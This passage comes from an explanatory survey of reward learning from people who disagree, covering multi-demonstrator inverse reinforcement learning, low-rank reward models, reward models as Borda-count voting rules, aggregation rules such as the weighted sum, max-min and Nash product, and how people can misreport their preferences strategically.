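Adding people never enlarges the set of remaining rewards, and it certainly shrinks the set when a newcomer spends enough time, relative to her allowed shortfall, in places that nobody else visited. The remaining rewards can provably come arbitrarily close to ones that make the best policy optimal, even if no demonstrator is close to optimal. This requires that the limits on shortfall be nearly tight and that the demonstrators together visit enough different places.

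One test used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that work as shortcuts, where each simulated demonstrator knew one portal. This means 19 of the 20 demonstrators walk past any given portal, which a pooled fit treats as evidence against using it. The test measured how far the truly best policy fell short under the learned reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043 with the new method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with a pooled maximum entropy fit.

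A second test used a scoring model built on a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and trained using five simulated demonstrators who could each use only one of five arithmetic tools. On average, the model scored the correct answer above a nearly correct one 70% of the time, compared with 32% for the pooled fit. Always giving both answers the same score would have given a result of 50%.

The method has trouble when one person has a different goal. Suppose a third driver avoids both shortcuts because she likes the scenery, and the observer assumes she too loses at most 5 minutes. Under any savings that add up to 10 minutes, she loses at least 10, so no reward fits all three drivers. The observer can at least tell from this contradiction that something is wrong. But the limits are often unknown, and Kim and colleagues then suggest treating them as adjustable settings that start loose and are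 gradually tightened. A limit of 10 minutes for the third driver removes the contradiction, but it treats her taste for scenery as bad driving.

### A shared task with personal styles

Another approach is to model the shared and personal parts of the reward separately. *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation* (Chen, Paleja and colleagues, 2020) represents the reward for each demonstration style as a task reward common to everyone plus a weighted style reward. Training penalises large style rewards, so what the styles have in common tends to end up in the task reward.

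They tested this on a simulated cart that must keep a pendulum upright, with 20 styles of balancing. The learned task reward had a correlation of 0.998 with the true one, compared with 0.51 for a standard method that fitted one reward to all the styles. For a simulated hopping robot with two styles, the correlations were 0.943 and 0.89. They also had ten people guide a robot arm through three kinds of table-tennis stroke. After 30 minutes of training for each kind of stroke, the robot hit 83% of the balls fed to it.

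The method requires a style label for every demonstration and assumes that everyone prioritizes the task over their style. If someone does not share the task, the penalty can move part of their goal into the task reward, where it affects everyone.

*Strategy Discovery and Mixture in Lifelong Learning from Heterogeneous Demonstration* (Jayanthi, Chen and Gombolay, 2022) removes the need for labels. When a new demonstration arrives, the method tries to reproduce it by mixing the styles it already has. If no mixture comes close enough, it trains a new style and keeps that style if it reproduces the demonstration better than the best mixture did.

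The number of styles the method finds varies between runs. On 100 demonstrations made from five basic styles and mixtures of them, it found five styles in one run and nine in another.

### Sorting people into groups

If people have several different goals, a method can try to sort them into groups and learn one reward per group. The difficulty is that the groups depend on the rewards and the rewards depend on the groups. The usual solution is to guess one and alternate, which Babeş-Vroman and colleagues applied to IRL in 2011:

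1. Choose the number of groups and give each group a starting reward.
2. For each person, calculate how probable her whole record is under each group's reward. Use these probabilities to divide her among the groups, for example 90% in one and 10% in another.
3. Refit each group's reward, counting each person's record in proportion to her share in the group.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the shares stop changing.

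Suppose that four people each compare similar pairs of replies ten times, with X standing for the longer reply. Start with two equally large groups, one that picks X 60% of the time and one that picks it 40% of the time. This is what happens:

| Person | Times X chosen | Share in group 1 at first | Share in group 1 at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 9 | 96% | over 99% |
| Ben | 8 | 92% | over 99% |
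| Carla | 1 | 4% | under 1% |
| Dev | 5 | 50% | 15% |

After the first refit, group 1 picks X 77% of the time and group 2 picks it 28% of the time. The final figures are 83% and 28%. Group 1 describes Ana and Ben well. Group 2 combines Carla, who picks X 10% of the time, with Dev, who picks it 50% of the time. Dev fits neither group, and including him in group 2 makes the estimate for Carla too high.

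A third group would solve this. With a fourth, everyone would have their own reward, and nobody's answers would help predict anyone else's. Some methods set the number of groups automatically, using a prior that always leaves some chance that the next person belongs to a new group.

The fitting step is harder in IRL because it requires inferring each group's reward from sequences of actions. A group's reward is more ambiguous when the group has few people. Letting people belong partly to several groups helps, because each person can then contribute evidence about more than one group's reward.

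Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured what happens when the number of groups is wrong. Their simulated worlds included a four-room maze containing coloured objects and a recommender system whose users tire of topics they click on often. Both had eight people, four who cared about a single colour or topic and four who had mixed tastes.

The researchers compared each person's inferred rewards with the true ones in states that she had never visited but others had. With 10,000 decisions per person, the correlations were as follows:

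| Number of groups | Maze | Recommender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 0.53 | 0.29 |

One reward for everybody was nearly useless in both worlds. With more than one group, the best number of groups depended on the world and the amount of data. In a simulated driving task with five people, giving each person their own group worked best with 10,000 decisions each (a correlation of 0.77) and worst with 100 (−0.17). With 100 decisions, two groups worked best, but the correlation was only 0.23.

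### Mixing a few shared components

Sorting people into groups works badly when they have mixed tastes. Tran and colleagues therefore propose a method that gives each of N people a personal mixture of k shared components, where k is much smaller than N. The method is *low-rank*, meaning it treats a large table of data as the product of two much smaller ones. It has three steps.

The first step describes behaviour with a table that has one row per person and one column per state-action pair. Each entry is the log-odds that the person takes that action instead of a fixed reference action. Many entries are missing because people do not visit every state. The method assumes that every row is a weighted sum of the same k component rows. It searches for the components and personal weights that make the observed actions most probable, with a penalty on large values.

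The second step turns the components into rewards. All the people act under the same dynamics, so their behaviour leaves one number per state undetermined. The method fixes this number by assuming that the average reward over actions in each state is known and is the same for everyone. The experiments set this average to zero, which would be wrong for the woman in the library and the café, because she gets 1 in the café whichever action she takes.

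Once the averages are fixed, rewards are a linear function of log-probabilities apart from a constant term, so the method needs to convert only the k components.

The third step combines the reward components using each person's weights from the first step. This gives N different rewards but requires only k computationally heavy calculations. The method skips a correction that would make each person's probabilities add up to 1. In tests, including the correction improved accuracy in five of twelve comparisons, worsened it in five and made no clear difference in two. Calculations with the correction took 1.1 to 1.9 times as long.

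A person doesn't have to visit every state, because other people's visits can supply the missing information. Suppose each commuter's log-odds of crossing a bridge are a weighted sum of two shared components. One commuter has weights of 1 and 0 and log-odds of 2, so the first component is 2 at the bridge. Another has weights of 0 and 1 and log-odds of −1, so the second component is −1 there. A third commuter never goes near the bridge, but her choices elsewhere show that her weights are 0.5 and 0.5. Her predicted log-odds of crossing are 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, or a probability of 62%.

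If both visitors had weights of 1 and 0, their visits to the bridge would give no information about the second component, and the prediction for the third commuter could be badly wrong. The people who visit a state must therefore have sufficiently different weights. Each person must also visit states varied enough to reveal her weights.

In a test of this, the error in one direction of variation grew as more observations were deleted from the people who contributed most to that direction at certain states. Deleting the same number of observations without targeting those people increased the error less.

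For states that a person had not visited, the method did better than the best grouping in every world. With 10,000 decisions per person, it reached a correlation of 0.72 in both the maze and the recommender and 0.84 in the driving task. With 100 decisions, it reached 0.71 in the driving task.

The method also scales well. As the population grew from 8 to 128 people, its running time rose as N to the power 0.21, or by a factor of about 1.8, while the time to fit each person separately rose by a factor of roughly 16. At 128 people, the method was about 13 times faster than a comparable separate fit in the driving task, 6 times in the maze and 4 times in the recommender.

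The researchers tested transfer to new conditions only in the recommender, by showing users their favourite topics less often. This pushed users into states that were rare in their own records. For every extra 10 percentage points of time spent in such states, two methods that fit rewards without shared components lost about 17 percentage points of the best achievable reward. The low-rank method showed no clear loss.

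All of this evidence comes from simulated people, whose rewards Tran and colleagues built from four hidden features. That design suits a method that mixes a few components. They say they have yet to validate the method on real behaviour.

Errors in k matter less than errors in the number of groups. Accuracy fell gradually when k was too small and levelled off when it was too large. In the recommender, accuracy stopped improving at four components. The assumption concerns people's choices, not their hidden rewards, so one can check it against data, for example by testing whether more components predict held-out choices better.

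The method can add a new person without a complete refit by keeping the components fixed and estimating only that person's weights. Learning the components from 128 people instead of 8 raised the correlation for newcomers by about 0.15. Doing the same with groups lowered it by about 0.25.

The method still works poorly for a person with an unusual goal. If a newcomer is afraid of bridges and nobody in the first population was, there may be no mixture of the existing components that describes her, but the method will assign her one anyway. Refitting with a larger k can give her a component of her own, but the method can learn that component only from her behaviour, and so only in the states she has visited.

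## What a single reward model computes when people disagree

Methods that learn a separate reward for each person need to know who gave which answer. Developers who train chatbots usually pool everyone's comparisons instead and fit one score to each reply. When people disagree, the scores still rank the replies, so the fitting procedure acts as a voting rule, whether or not the developers intended it to.

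### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a person's feedback but that the reward model does not receive. This includes the person's identity, random lapses in judgement, and the instructions raters were given. For example, developers may ask some raters which reply is more helpful and others which is less harmful, then merge the answers.

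In the formal model, each option has a utility that depends on the hidden context, and the person picks the option with the higher utility. For any pair of options, pooled data can show only the share of judgements that favour one over the other.

### Why the fit ranks options by Borda count

Their main theorem is that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to these shares ranks the options by Borda count, that is, by each option's average share of support against the others.

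Suppose 60% of people rank A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A. A gets 60% against B and 60% against C, so its Borda score, the average of the two, is 0.6. B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, which averages 0.7. C gets 40% against A and 0% against B, which averages 0.2. B scores highest, although a majority ranks A first.

The best-fitting scores are 0 for A, about 0.3 for B and about −1.2 for C. They imply these predictions:

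| Pair | Actual share | Fitted prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

Every prediction is wrong, but the totals are right. The predicted and actual shares both add up to 1.2 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C.

The slope of the loss with respect to option A's score is the sum, over A's opponents, of A's predicted share minus its actual share. This slope is zero at the best fit, so each option's predicted shares must add up to the same total as its actual shares. Of any two options, the one with the higher score has a higher predicted share against every third option and more than 50% against the other. Its predicted total is therefore higher, and so is its actual total, which is its Borda score times the number of opponents.

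*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equality of totals to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on calculating tournament results. As in any Borda election, people whose preferences are used to fit the model can gain by misreporting them.

The theorem has three conditions. The model must be free to give every option any score, people must compare all pairs equally often, and there must be enough data to know the share for every pair. (If some option wins every comparison, its best score is infinite, but a small penalty on large scores solves this without changing the ranking.)

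The condition on data matters in practice, because many pairs get only one judgement. Suppose a different random person judges each of the three pairs. A wins if both people who judge it favour it, which has a 36% chance. B wins if the person who judges A against B favours B, which has a 40% chance. In the remaining 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, and all three scores are equal.

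### The choice of comparisons can decide the winner

If nobody compares anything with C, A beats B by 60 to 40. Whoever chooses the comparisons can therefore choose the winner.

Halpern and colleagues' version of the theorem allows unequal sampling. If both replies in each pair come independently from the same pool, the fit ranks replies by their average support against a reply drawn from that pool. In the example, B wins if C makes up more than a fifth of the pool, and A wins if it makes up less. A chatbot can thus reverse the ranking of A and B by producing C more often, even though nobody has changed their mind about either.

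Near-duplicates have the same effect. With one copy of each reply, C is a third of the pool and B wins. With three phrasings of A, three of B and one of C, C is a seventh of the pool and A wins. Language models often produce many paraphrases of one answer, so this could easily happen by accident. In 2025, Procaccia and colleagues proposed correcting for this by giving less weight to replies with many close neighbours, which requires developers to decide how to measure closeness.

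When the pairs do not come from independent draws, even the weighted Borda count can fail. If people compare A with B and B with C, but never A with C, a Bradley-Terry model can match both shares, and it puts A first. If they compare A with C and B with C, but never A with B, the model puts B first, because B always beats C and A beats C only 60% of the time.

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) describe the fit in a way that covers all these cases. The fit selects the available model whose predictions come closest to the actual shares, with each pair weighted by how often people compared it. Closeness here means low Kullback-Leibler divergence, which penalises confident errors heavily. This description still holds when the model can't give every option its own score, although the Borda ranking may not hold.

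### How Borda count differs from averaging utilities

A single reward model may not estimate how good each option is on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a college-admissions assistant. A company trains the assistant on its customers' preferences, including whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content, so training makes the assistant mention the grant less often. The students who need the grant lose far more than the others gain.

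Suppose that 80% of students lose 1 point of utility when the assistant mentions the grant, and the other 20%, who have low incomes, gain 20 points. Mentioning it raises average utility by 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2 points, but only 20% of the comparisons favor it. If the low-income students gained only 2 points, mentioning the grant would lower average utility by 0.4 points, yet the comparisons would be the same.

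Therefore, no method can reliably recover the average from such comparisons alone, regardless of how many there are or which loss function it uses. Numerical ratings would be enough if people reported their utilities accurately, because a least-squares fit to ratings converges to the average.

The two approaches treat strong feelings differently. In a Borda count, each person contributes the share of options that she ranks below the one in question, so a student who desperately needs the grant information counts no more than one who slightly prefers it. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that this can be an advantage, since catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Halpern and colleagues say that Borda count favours broadly acceptable replies, and mention the classic criticism that these can be bland.

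Borda count and average utility give the same ranking when the hidden context only adds independent noise from the same distribution to each option's utility. But they can differ even if the majority prefers the option with the higher average in every pair. Suppose 60% of people value A at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value B at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values C at 2. The average utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2, and a majority prefers A to B, A to C, and B to C. The Borda scores are 0.6, 0.65 and 0.25, so the reward model ranks B first.

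### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is *distributional preference learning*. The model predicts a distribution of scores for each option, which represents how its value varies with the hidden context. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for a bell curve. The probability that A beats B is then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

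where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version predicts a probability for each of ten evenly spaced scores. In both, training makes the observed choices as probable as possible.

Pooled comparisons among several options can reveal a spread in scores. In the example with 60% and 40%, A gets 60% against both B and C, although B always beats C. A single score for A cannot explain this, but a wide spread can. If B has a mean of 1 and C a mean of 0, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and A has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 20, the predicted shares are 60% for A over B, 62% for A over C and nearly 100% for B over C.

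A has the highest mean, but a cautious system might prefer B, whose value hardly varies. Ranking options by a low percentile of their distributions can build in this caution. The 1st percentile is about −41 for A and 0.8 for B.

The researchers tested this on a public dataset from Anthropic, in which people had judged some pairs of chatbot replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The type of request usually revealed which standard applied, so to hide this context they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. They then fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7B to score replies.

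One test measured how often each scoring model preferred the harmful reply in 187 pairs of replies to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Another measured how often each model agreed with people about which reply to an ordinary request was more helpful. "Cautious" models use the 1st percentile.

| Scoring model | Training labels | Prefers harmful reply | Agrees on helpfulness |
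| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| One score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| One score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a spread of scores did not help by itself. When ranking replies by their mean scores, both distributional models preferred the harmful reply more often than the ordinary model did. The improvement came from ranking replies more cautiously, by the 1st percentile of their predicted scores. Jailbroken replies tend to score well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness, so they have a wide spread and a poor 1st percentile. The experiment tested only the scores and did not train a chatbot on them.

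The spread can also show that a dataset contains hidden context. The researchers computed the proportion of the variation in scores that comes from differences between replies; the rest comes from hidden context. For the bell-curve model, the proportion was 0.89 with helpfulness labels, 0.77 with harmlessness labels and 0.53 with both. For the ten-score model, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The bell-curve model produced 0.53 with mixed labels, while the ten-score model produced it with harmlessness labels alone, so the number is useful only in comparison with a baseline from the same kind of model.

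A wide spread in pooled answers doesn't show whether people disagree or are each unsure. Avoiding options with a wide spread can also hurt a minority. Students differ sharply over information about the Pell Grant, so a cautious system might mention it even less.

### Models that cannot score every reply freely

A real reward model has to score replies that nobody has judged, so it computes scores from features that many replies share. This violates the theorem's first condition.

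When the model can give each reply any score, the Borda ranking always respects *unanimity*, meaning that if everyone prefers one reply to another, the preferred reply gets the higher score. This is because the preferred reply also does at least as well against every third option. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that unanimity can fail when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features.

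Their counterexample can be told as a choice between chatbot replies that vary in detail and warmth. Sixty percent of raters value the two features equally. The other 40% want as little detail as possible and don't care about warmth. A long reply has detail 2 and warmth 1, a medium reply has 1 and 1, and a short reply has 0 and 0. The larger group prefers longer replies and the smaller group prefers shorter ones, so raters split 60 to 40 on every pair.

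By symmetry, the best fit assigns equal value to the step from short to medium and the step from medium to long. The first step adds one unit of detail and one of warmth, while the second adds only one unit of detail, so the weight on warmth must be zero.

Each reply now also gets a near-identical twin. The short reply's twin has 0.01 less detail and 0.02 more warmth, so everyone prefers it to the original. This comparison barely changes the weights, so the model still scores replies almost entirely by detail and gives the twin a lower score than the original.

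A more flexible model may not solve the problem. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) proves that unanimity can also fail when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or comes from a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitably bounded parameters. The counterexamples use more replies for larger models. For polynomials, they use 8 replies for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. If the list of replies is fixed, a flexible enough model can give each one its own score, and the Borda result holds again. The proofs do not cover deep networks that learn their own features, which developers commonly use.

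Hollender and Kraiczy also studied whether choosing the data differently could fix the problem. In the counterexample, the many comparisons between replies that differ greatly in detail outweigh the single small comparison on which everyone agrees. If the differences between compared replies point equally often in every direction and all have the same length, then under suitable assumptions a weighted-sum model respects unanimity, even for pairs that nobody has compared. It can still contradict the majority's ranking. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) instead makes agreement with unanimous preferences a constraint on any solution.

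Even a flexible reward model can't always fit pooled preferences, because they can go in a circle when each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. To match each result, a Bradley-Terry model needs a score gap of log 2 (about 0.69), but the three gaps around the circle must add up to zero. All three options have a Borda score of 0.5, so the fitted model gives them equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair.

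Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, divide a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts: loss from treating different replies as the same, and loss from forcing inconsistent majorities into a single score. As the representation of replies becomes more detailed, the first part shrinks and the second tends to grow. In their tests, which included joke ratings and sushi rankings, the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. Disagreement alone can't explain the rise beyond that level, because a model can always ignore the extra detail and so its best possible loss is never higher. The rise must come from imperfect fitting or estimation.

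### Loss functions as voting rules

Even when every option has its own score, the loss function affects which option wins. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) compares losses with classical voting rules and describes the Bradley-Terry loss and two common alternatives, the exponential and hinge losses, as "Borda-like". The label is only approximate. In the 60–40 example with A, B and C, the exponential loss also puts B first, but the hinge loss, which is zero once the preferred option leads by 1, gives A and B equal scores.

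One proposed loss approximates the *Kemeny rule*, which selects the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual judgements. Each judgement adds nearly 1 to this loss if the model clearly contradicts it and nearly 0 if the model clearly agrees. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, the penalty for an error keeps growing with the score gap. In the example, the ranking A, B, C contradicts 40% of judgements on two pairs, while B, A, C contradicts 60% on one pair and 40% on another, so the Kemeny rule ranks A first.

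This loss is almost flat where the model is confidently wrong, so training barely corrects such errors. An and colleagues' proof concerns the best possible fit and does not show that training will find it.

They also propose a loss for the *Copeland rule*, which ranks options by how many head-to-head majorities they win. The evidence for this loss is weaker. They prove that it identifies which option the majority prefers when pairs are considered one at a time, but the Bradley-Terry loss does too. In simulations with five to nine options, each with its own score, the Kemeny loss always chose an option that beat all the others head to head when one existed, while the Bradley-Terry loss often did not.

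Developers can also change the voting rule without changing the loss. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers record only the majority's choice for each pair and discard the size of the majority as noise. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to those labels follows the Copeland rule. In the example, A wins both of its pairwise contests, so it ranks first.

None of these losses would help the low-income students, because with only two options, mentioning the grant or not, the Borda, Kemeny and Copeland rules all follow the majority. Giving the reward model each student's income would help, because the model could then learn to score the grant information highly for the students who need it.

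## Rules for combining rewards, and people who answer strategically

A developer who has learned a separate reward for each group may still need one system to serve all of them. For example, a city has only one schedule for its traffic lights. An *aggregation rule* turns several people's rewards into one choice.

Suppose 60% of residents drive and 40% take the bus. Schedule X favours cars, Z favours buses, and Y is in between. Each resident values the schedules as follows:

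| Schedule | Value to a driver | Value to a bus passenger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X | 10 | 0 |
| Y | 5 | 4 |
| Z | 0 | 10 |

Four common kinds of rule give these results:

- The *weighted sum* multiplies each group's value by a weight and adds the results. With population shares as weights, X scores 6, Y 4.6 and Z 4, so X wins.
- *Max-min* picks the option that is best for whoever does worst under it. The minimum is 0 for X and Z and 4 for Y, so Y wins.
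- The *Nash product* multiplies everyone's values together. X and Z score 0 because someone gets nothing, so Y wins.
- *Majority-based rules* look only at which option more people prefer. X beats both alternatives by 60 to 40.

### The case for and against each rule

The main argument for the weighted sum is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose a society's choices among gambles obey the usual axioms of rational choice, and the society is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. Then it must be maximising a weighted sum of its members' utilities, though the theorem does not determine the weights.

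Maximising the sum can also leave some people with nothing, as X does to bus passengers. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) estimated the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot replies. Maximising the sum left some of them worse off than a coin toss between the replies would have.

Max-min protects the worst-off person, but it ignores everyone else's gains. It would choose an option worth 4.1 to everybody over one worth 4 to one person and 1,000 to all the others.

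A compromise is to maximise the weighted sum while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. If the city can use different schedules on different days and guarantees each group an average of 2, the best plan is X on 80% of days and Z on 20%. This gives drivers 8 and passengers 2, and the weighted sum falls from 6 to 5.6. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such a guarantee is equivalent to giving extra weight to the people it protects. Here the passengers' weight rises from 0.4 to 0.6, which makes X and Z tie. In the chatbot data, such guarantees removed the worst outcomes, and a small number of people accounted for the drop in the average.

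Alternating also changes the max-min choice. Running X on half the days and Z on the other half gives each group 5, which is at least as good for everyone as Y. Y is the best compromise only if the city must run the same schedule every day.

Maximising the Nash product favours balanced outcomes but takes everyone's reward into account, not just that of the worst-off. Halpern and colleagues compare a reply worth 2 to everyone with a reply worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. With two people, both replies have a sum of 4, but the first has a product of 4 and the second a product of 3. If the city can alternate between X and Z, maximising the Nash product means choosing X on 60% of days and Z on 40%, matching the sizes of the groups.

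The weakness of the Nash product is that it depends on where each person's zero is. If we add 10 to every value for drivers, their preferences stay the same, and so does the choice of the weighted sum. But the Nash product now picks Z. (With each group's value raised to the power of its population share, Z scores 10, Y about 8.8 and X still 0.)

Majority-based rules need only people's rankings, so they avoid the question of how to set the scale and zero of each person's reward. But they ignore how much people care, and majorities can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A *maximal lottery* handles cycles by choosing at random, with probabilities set so that no alternative is preferred to the lottery's pick more than half the time. If the three margins in the cycle are equal, each alternative gets a one-third chance.

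Halpern and colleagues report guarantees for maximal lotteries, assuming that everyone's values lie between 0 and 1 and that people answer comparisons with reliability β. For large β, the best possible average value is at most about β/2 times the average value under a maximal lottery. No rule that uses only one comparison per person has a better worst case. For the Borda winner, the worst-case factor is at least about β.

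### Comparing one person's scale with another's

Multiplying all the passengers' values by three makes Y worth 12 to them and Z worth 30. The weighted sum is then 6 for X, 7.8 for Y and 12 for Z, so Z wins.

Choices between sure options can't reveal this change, because the passengers still rank Z over Y over X. Gambles don't reveal it either. Before the change, passengers are indifferent between Y and a gamble with a 40% chance of Z and a 60% chance of X, since both are worth 4. Afterwards, both are worth 12, so the passengers are still indifferent.

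How often a person makes errors determines only the product of β and the scale of her reward, not either one separately. A method that assumes the same β for everyone therefore treats a person who answers consistently as though she had more at stake.

The rules react differently to the tripling:

| Rule | One schedule: before | One schedule: after | Alternating: before | Alternating: after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
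| Weighted sum | X | Z | X always | Z always |
| Max-min | Y | Y | X 50%, Z 50% | X 75%, Z 25% |
| Nash product | Y | Y | X 60%, Z 40% | X 60%, Z 40% |
| Majority | X | X | X always | X always |

Under max-min with alternation, passengers get their favourite schedule less often after the change, because it takes fewer days of Z to satisfy them.

The weighted sum and max-min therefore need an assumption about how one person's units compare with another's, which preference data can't provide. A common solution is to rescale everyone's values, for example to run from 0 to 1, but the result then depends on which options are on the list. Suppose the city's survey also includes a new tunnel, which drivers value at 20 and passengers at 0, but which the city can't afford. The drivers' rescaled values for X and Y are then half what they would be without the tunnel. Among the affordable options, X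 scores 0.3, Y 0.31 and Z 0.4, so Z wins, whereas X wins if the survey leaves out the tunnel.

Asking each person more questions doesn't remove the need for this assumption. Halpern and colleagues report that under certain models of choice, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the mix of preferences. Developers could then apply any of these rules, but the common scale would still come from the model of choice.

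### Learning the rewards first and the trade-off later

A developer can avoid fixing the weights in advance. Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, learn a separate reward from each expert's demonstrations and then find the weights by asking a person to compare the results:

1. Use IRL to learn one reward function per expert.
2. Start with every set of non-negative weights up to a fixed size equally plausible, and train an agent on the average weighted sum.
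3. Show a person two examples of the agent's behaviour and ask which is better. Choose the pair whose answer should rule out the most sets of weights.
4. Update the plausibility of each set with a Bradley-Terry model, and continue training.

In one test, a simulated agent had 75 steps to lead six lost people out of a burning building and fight the fire. The researchers wrote the reward for fighting the fire by hand, and the agent learned the reward for helping people from 50 simulated demonstrations. After 25 comparisons, it saved 5.8 people on average and spent 40 steps fighting the fire. The method of Christiano and colleagues learns a single reward from comparisons alone, without the demonstrations or the handwritten reward. After 1,000 comparisons, it saved 5.6 people and spent 12 steps fighting the fire.

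In another test, one demonstrator helped people and another cleaned, and both avoided breaking vases. A simulated hostile judge then always preferred the behaviour that broke more vases. The agent still learned to break fewer, because it kept the two learned rewards separate, both discouraged breaking vases, and their weights could not be negative.

But one person still decides the trade-off. The method also considers only weighted sums, and no weights make Y the best schedule in the traffic example. Peschl and colleagues rescale each expert's reward by the total that an agent imitating that expert collects. The later comparisons can correct a poor choice of scale, but random answers made the results much worse, even when only 10% of the answers were random.

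### When a false answer pays

All of these rules start from people's reported preferences, and people may gain by misreporting them. Consider again the case in which 60% of people rank A over B over C, the other 40% rank B over C over A, and a fitted reward model puts B first because it follows the Borda count. If the 60% claim to rank C over B, they get A. The 40% can then respond by claiming to rank C first:

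| Reports | A | B | C | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone is honest | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | B |
| The 60% claim A over C over B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | A |
| The 40% also claim C over B over A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 | C |

Both groups have a reason to lie, and they end up with C, although everyone prefers B to C.

Whether people gain by lying depends on how the system uses the scores. In the table, the system always chooses the option with the highest score. Wojtowicz and colleagues analyse a system that is given two options at a time and picks each with the probability that the fitted model predicts. Suppose A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0 to the 60%, and every pair is equally likely. They get 1.27 on average if they are honest and 1.07 if they lie about B and C. Lying leaves them worse off because the fit preserves each option's total share of the votes, so a false vote for C makes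 the system choose C more often.

People can still gain in such a system by overstating weak preferences. If someone would honestly choose one reply 60% of the time, the system gives her that reply more often if she always chooses it. Developers also usually train a chatbot to favour high-scoring replies, which brings it closer to the system in the table.

People can also gain by lying under other rules. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two people. Ana cares only about detail in a chatbot's replies, and Ben cares only about warmth. Reply P scores 0.5 on both, while reply Q scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. If both answer honestly, their rewards sum to 1 for P and 0.75 for Q, so Ana gets P, which is worth 0.5 to her. If she pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail, the sums become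 0.5 and 0.75, and she gets Q, which is worth 0.75 to her. A similar example works for max-min.

When the rule adds up rewards, a single liar can do great damage. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which everyone but one person gains a moderate amount from one reply and nothing from another, while the remaining person gains a tiny amount from the second reply. By claiming the strongest possible liking for a feature of the second reply that nobody actually cares about, this person outweighs everyone else combined.

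These are theoretical results, but people have deliberately fed misleading data to a learning system. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. Within a day, pranksters had taught it to make racist comments by sending it many extreme messages.

### Gibbard's theorem

When there are only two options, a majority vote gives nobody a reason to lie, because voting for the option you like less can only help it win. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that rules with three or more possible outcomes rarely have this property. If people can have any preferences and the rule is deterministic, everyone has a strategy that is best whatever others do only when the rule lets a single person decide.

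In 1978, Gibbard extended the result to rules that involve chance. If no one can gain by answering strategically, such a rule must be a random mixture of procedures in which a single person chooses from a menu and procedures in which the outcome is always one of two fixed options.

Gibbard's theorem covers any procedure in which people's actions together determine an outcome, so it applies to demonstrating a task to a robot as well as to voting.

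### Making people live with their own demonstrations

In an *assistance game*, an agent tries to maximise a person's reward without knowing what that reward is. The person benefits from teaching the agent well because they share a goal. In a *multi-principal assistance game*, the agent serves several people and maximises, for example, the sum of their rewards. Each person wants only her own reward to be high, so she may mislead the agent about what it is.

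Maximum entropy IRL is easy to manipulate because it matches the average of the demonstrators' feature totals. If one person wants a robot to clean for 5 hours a day and the only other demonstrator cleans for 1 hour, the first person can get that result by cleaning for 9 hours, which makes the average 5. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) shows that a computer can find the most useful false demonstration quickly, so the difficulty of the calculation doesn't prevent manipulation.

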